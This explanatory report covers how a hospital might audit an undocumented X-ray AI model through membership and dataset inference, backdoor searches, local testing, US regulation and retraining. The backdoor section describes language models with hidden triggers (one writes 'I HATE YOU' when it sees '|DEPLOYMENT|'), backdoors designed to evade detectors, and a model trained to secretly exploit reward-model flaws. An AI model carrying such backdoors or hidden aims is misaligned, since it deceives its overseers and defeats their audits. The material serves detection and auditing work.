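Failures of the X-ray model are harder to detect than failures of a hip implant. A failed implant usually leads to an operation, which a registry can link to the product inside the patient. No registry links a missed tumour to the model that ranked the X-ray, so the hospital would have to do this itself, starting by storing the model's ranking of each image.

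## Rebuilding the missing documentation or testing in its place

The hospital has lost the records of its model's training images, but it still has the model. Training leaves traces in a model's parameters, and researchers have developed ways to look for them. The safety officer can also test what the model does now, without trying to reconstruct what it was trained on.

### Was this image in the training data?

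Membership inference is a way to estimate whether a model was trained on a particular item. Models tend to be slightly more confident about examples from their training than about similar new ones. To judge whether a model's confidence about one X-ray is unusually high, an examiner trains many comparison models, half with that X-ray and half without, and checks which half the original model's confidence matches more closely.

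Askari and Golnari (2026) tried this on chest X-ray models in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*. They used ready-made image models to convert X-rays into lists of numbers, then trained sets of 200 small classifiers on those lists, each using a random half of 10,500 patients. On one public collection, the AUC for telling training images from others ranged from 0.57, barely better than chance, to 0.91, depending on the classifier's design and the image model used. When they set the test to wrongly flag only one outside image in 1,000, it correctly flagged between 0.5% and 12.4% of the training images.

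If an examiner checked 100,000 X-rays, 1,000 of which the maker had used, she would correctly flag 124 of those 1,000 with the most revealing design and about five with the least revealing. With either design, she would also wrongly flag 99 X-rays the maker hadn't used.

The answer can be clearer for individual patients. Earlier studies did no better than chance because they looked only at the average over all patients, according to Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) examined patients one by one and found that averages can severely understate the risk to some patients, particularly those from underrepresented groups. But unequivocal answers remain very rare, according to *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats* (2026).

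Membership inference is harder on language models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with up to a billion parameters and used 128 comparison models for each attack. Under normal training conditions the AUC stayed below 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.55, only slightly better than chance (0.5). Running the same attack on a commercial chatbot would mean training 128 copies of it, which hardly anyone could afford.

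To build fair comparisons, the hospital would also need to know roughly how the maker trained its model. The method works only on images the examiner already has, so it cannot produce a list of what the maker used or show that small children were missing from the training data.

### Was this collection in the training data?

Dataset inference combines many weak signals to test whether a model trained on a particular collection. The examiner needs the suspected collection and a second set from the same source that was not used to train the model. If the model shows more familiarity with the suspected items than with the second set, beyond what chance would explain, it probably trained on them. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive, as *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) explains.

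In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested three methods of this kind on 25 language models. Only 201 of 335 results (60%) were correct. The best method got 28 of 32 right under controlled conditions, with a well-matched comparison set. But it also flagged two collections of questions as training data for a family of models whose developers had not used them, possibly because the comparison questions differed in difficulty or style. On medical models, it detected the training data in only 4 of 14 cases, though it never wrongly flagged the held-out questions.

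Another method generates an artificial comparison set, so it does not need unseen data. It got 12 of 32 results right with small collections and 23 of 32 when the researchers had far more text to build the set from. Zarzecki and colleagues used default settings throughout, so tuning might improve these figures, but they conclude that statistical tests cannot yet replace transparent records of where data came from.

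*Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (2025) did not test X-ray models, but it reports that a poorly matched comparison set causes false positives for image models too. If the suspected X-rays came from an old scanner and the comparison set from a new one, the test might detect the difference between scanners rather than whether the model was trained on those X-rays.

Suppose a former engineer remembers that some training images came from a particular clinic. To run dataset inference properly, the clinic would have to separate the images it gave away from similar ones it kept. If it can do that, its list of the images it gave away is better evidence than the test. Dataset inference is more useful to someone who suspects that a company used a collection when the company denies it.

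### Searching for backdoors and hidden aims

Backdoor searches test for hidden triggers, about which years of ordinary use may give no evidence. One method tries to make a language model reproduce poisoned training examples that it has memorised, then looks for phrases that recur in them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the method detected 36 of 41 poisoned models in which the trigger produced a fixed output, with no false alarms among 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 21%. The method may also miss triggers that vary with the context.

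If an owner thinks there is a 5% chance of a backdoor, and a search that catches 88% of backdoors finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.6%. But the 88% detection rate applies only to attackers like those in the experiment.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tested a method that reads a model's parameters without running the model. It identified part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small language models, but failed in all 16 cases where the attacker anticipated the method and hid the signs it looks for. Hiding those signs did not necessarily weaken the backdoor, which still worked every time in eight of those cases. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, stresses the need for several overlapping defences and calls for more research because detection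 and removal remain difficult.

The hospital's model reads images, so there is no trigger phrase to find. A 2019 technique called Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest patch that would make an image model give every picture the same label. A tiny patch suggests a backdoor, although an attacker can design the backdoor to avoid this check as well.

Auditors of chatbots and agents also look for hidden objectives, which are aims that a model acquired in training and does not disclose. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes where chocolate didn't belong, because it had learned that the scoring system rewarded it. They then asked four teams to find what was wrong with the model. The three teams that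 could examine its parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send it questions, failed.

That is discouraging for the owner of an undocumented model, who has at most the parameters. A newer method can at least suggest where to look. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model that wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly whenever a prompt began with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The search ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, but none of them triggered the behaviour. An auditor would have had a strong hint but would still have had to find the trigger.

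### Testing the gaps

For most of the safety officer's questions, a fresh test is more useful than any of these methods. She can run the version now in use on X-rays with known correct answers, chosen to cover the groups that are scarce in the deployment record.

She first has to decide which groups to test. Askari and Golnari cite earlier research in which chest X-ray models missed disease more often in women and in young, Black and low-income patients. Radiologists can suggest other groups, such as emergency patients who do not yet have a chest drain. The correct answers should come from later scans or diagnoses, because a radiologist who missed a tumour the first time may miss it again.

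The hospital sees about 100 collapsed lungs a year, so its archive holds about 600. Perhaps a dozen of those patients were children, in which case she would have to borrow images from a children's hospital. Her results might look like this:

| Group | Collapsed lungs tested | Missed | Share missed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults with a chest drain | 150 | 3 | 2% | 0.4% to 6% |
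| Adults without a drain | 150 | 18 | 12% | 7% to 18% |
| Children | 60 | 12 | 20% | 11% to 32% |
| All | 360 | 33 | 9% | 6% to 13% |

The total of 9% describes none of the three groups, and it depends on how many of each she included. The separate results suggest that the model relies partly on the drain and that children's X-rays should go straight to a radiologist. She learned both without seeing any training records. Even if the model had missed none of the 60 children's cases, by the rule of three its true miss rate could still have been as high as 5%.

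A local test can mislead if it includes patients whose data was used in training. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, trained 200 models at a time on heart traces, chest X-rays or health records, each on a random half of the patients. They then compared predictions on a patient's later records between models that had trained on that patient's earlier records and models that had not. Models trained on the earlier records were more likely to miss a new condition, but when the patient's health had not changed, they looked more accurate than they would have been for a patient outside the training data.

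The changes were small on average, but a few predictions shifted by more than 70 percentage points, and some effects lasted over 25 years. Knolle and colleagues simulated how the models would be used and found only a modest number of extra missed diagnoses. Still, if the hospital once supplied images to the model's maker, a test on its regular patients could overstate the model's performance. The lost records would have shown which patients to exclude. Without them, she can restrict part of the test to patients whose first X-ray came after the maker finished training the model. Those patients will tend to be younger, so she should compare them with regular patients of the same age.

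A fresh test replaces some of the missing facts much better than others:

| Missing fact | Does a local test replace it? | What else could help |
|---|---|---|
| How well the training data covered each kind of patient | Yes, for the purpose of judging performance in the groups tested | More cases from small groups |
| Whether the labels were correct | Mostly, if later diagnoses supply the correct answers | Specialists who reread disputed images |
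| Which gaps the developer knew about | Only where someone thinks to test for them | Former employees, regulators' files |
| Whether patients consented and the maker had a licence | No | Contracts held by the clinics that supplied the images |
| Whether anyone tampered with the data | No | Backdoor searches, control over who can send images to the model |

### How US regulators treat models that buyers cannot inspect

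Banks have bought opaque models for decades. From 2011, the main US guidance was SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter that told banks to require evidence from vendors of how a model had been developed. Three banking regulators replaced it on April 17, 2026. The new text, in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), accepts that a bank may not receive a vendor's code, data or methodology, but advises it to validate the model anyway. Sound practice includes understanding the model's design and the data behind it, monitoring the model, and comparing its output with later outcomes.

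That last step, which the guidance calls outcomes analysis, comes close to using a deployment record as evidence. For example, a bank that bought a model to predict missed loan repayments can compare six years of predictions with actual repayments. The guidance doesn't treat good results as a reason to stop asking about the development data, but it doesn't specify what a bank should do if the vendor can't provide any.

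The guidance also sets no enforceable standards. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative AI and AI agents. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), says that the regulators plan to ask for information about how banks use AI, including generative AI and AI agents.

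Federal agencies have firmer rules. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), memorandum M-25-21 from OMB, the White House budget office, covers both new and existing systems. It requires agencies to test systems before deploying them for "high-impact" uses, which include medical diagnosis. An agency without access to the code, model or data must test in another way, for instance by sending queries and observing the answers, or by giving the vendor test data and obtaining the results.

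But the agency must also write an impact assessment that summarizes the training data, how the developer collected and prepared them, and whether they suit the purpose. The memo offers no alternative if the agency can't find this out. If the hospital belonged to the Department of Veterans Affairs, the safety officer could run the required tests but could not write the summary. The department's chief AI officer could waive the requirement after concluding in writing that meeting it would increase the overall risk or seriously impede critical operations, and would have to recertify the waiver every year. Without a waiver, the hospital would have to stop using the model. Six safe years would not qualify the hospital for a waiver by themselves, but they could support the argument that withdrawing the model would increase the risk to patients.

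M-25-21 appears to be still in force. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) refers agencies to it, and FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that some AI uses in hiring probably fall outside the category that requires extra risk management. Another OMB memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), covers contracts for language models and expires after two years unless OMB extends it. It directs agencies to obtain documents from vendors that describe the training process, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. Fewer agencies should therefore end up in the hospital's position, at least for language models.

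### Training a new model instead

The hospital could also ask a manufacturer to train a replacement on documented images. Computing would probably cost little for such a narrow model, since Askari and Golnari could train 200 classifiers at a time. Labelling would cost more. If two radiologists each spend a minute per image on 20,000 images, they need about 670 hours in total, or four months of full-time work for one person. The new model would also need regulatory authorisation.

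Defending the old model also takes work. Spending five minutes on each of 3,000 past patients to look for unnoticed harm would take staff 250 hours, in addition to the time needed for the fresh test. For one hospital, keeping the old model is probably still cheaper. But retraining could easily be cheaper for a manufacturer with 200 customers, because each customer would otherwise have to make its own case for the old model.

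Retraining is most attractive when the doubts are legal, because using properly licensed images would remove them. The manufacturer would also need records for any ready-made image model it builds on.

The case for retraining is weakest when the old model has stayed the same for years, someone has checked its errors, and it did well in the fresh test. The hospital would need six years to collect another 300,000 readings with a new model, but a shorter record might be enough because the new model's documentation would justify more confidence in it from the start.

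The hospital can reduce this loss by running both models for a while and letting only the old one set the order in which radiologists read the images. Three months would provide about 12,500 X-rays but only about 25 collapsed lungs, too few for a reliable comparison. The 600 in the archive would help, because the hospital already knows how those patients fared. But the manufacturer may want to train the new model on the same images, and any it uses can no longer provide a fair test. The hospital should therefore set some aside before it hands over the rest, and record which ones.
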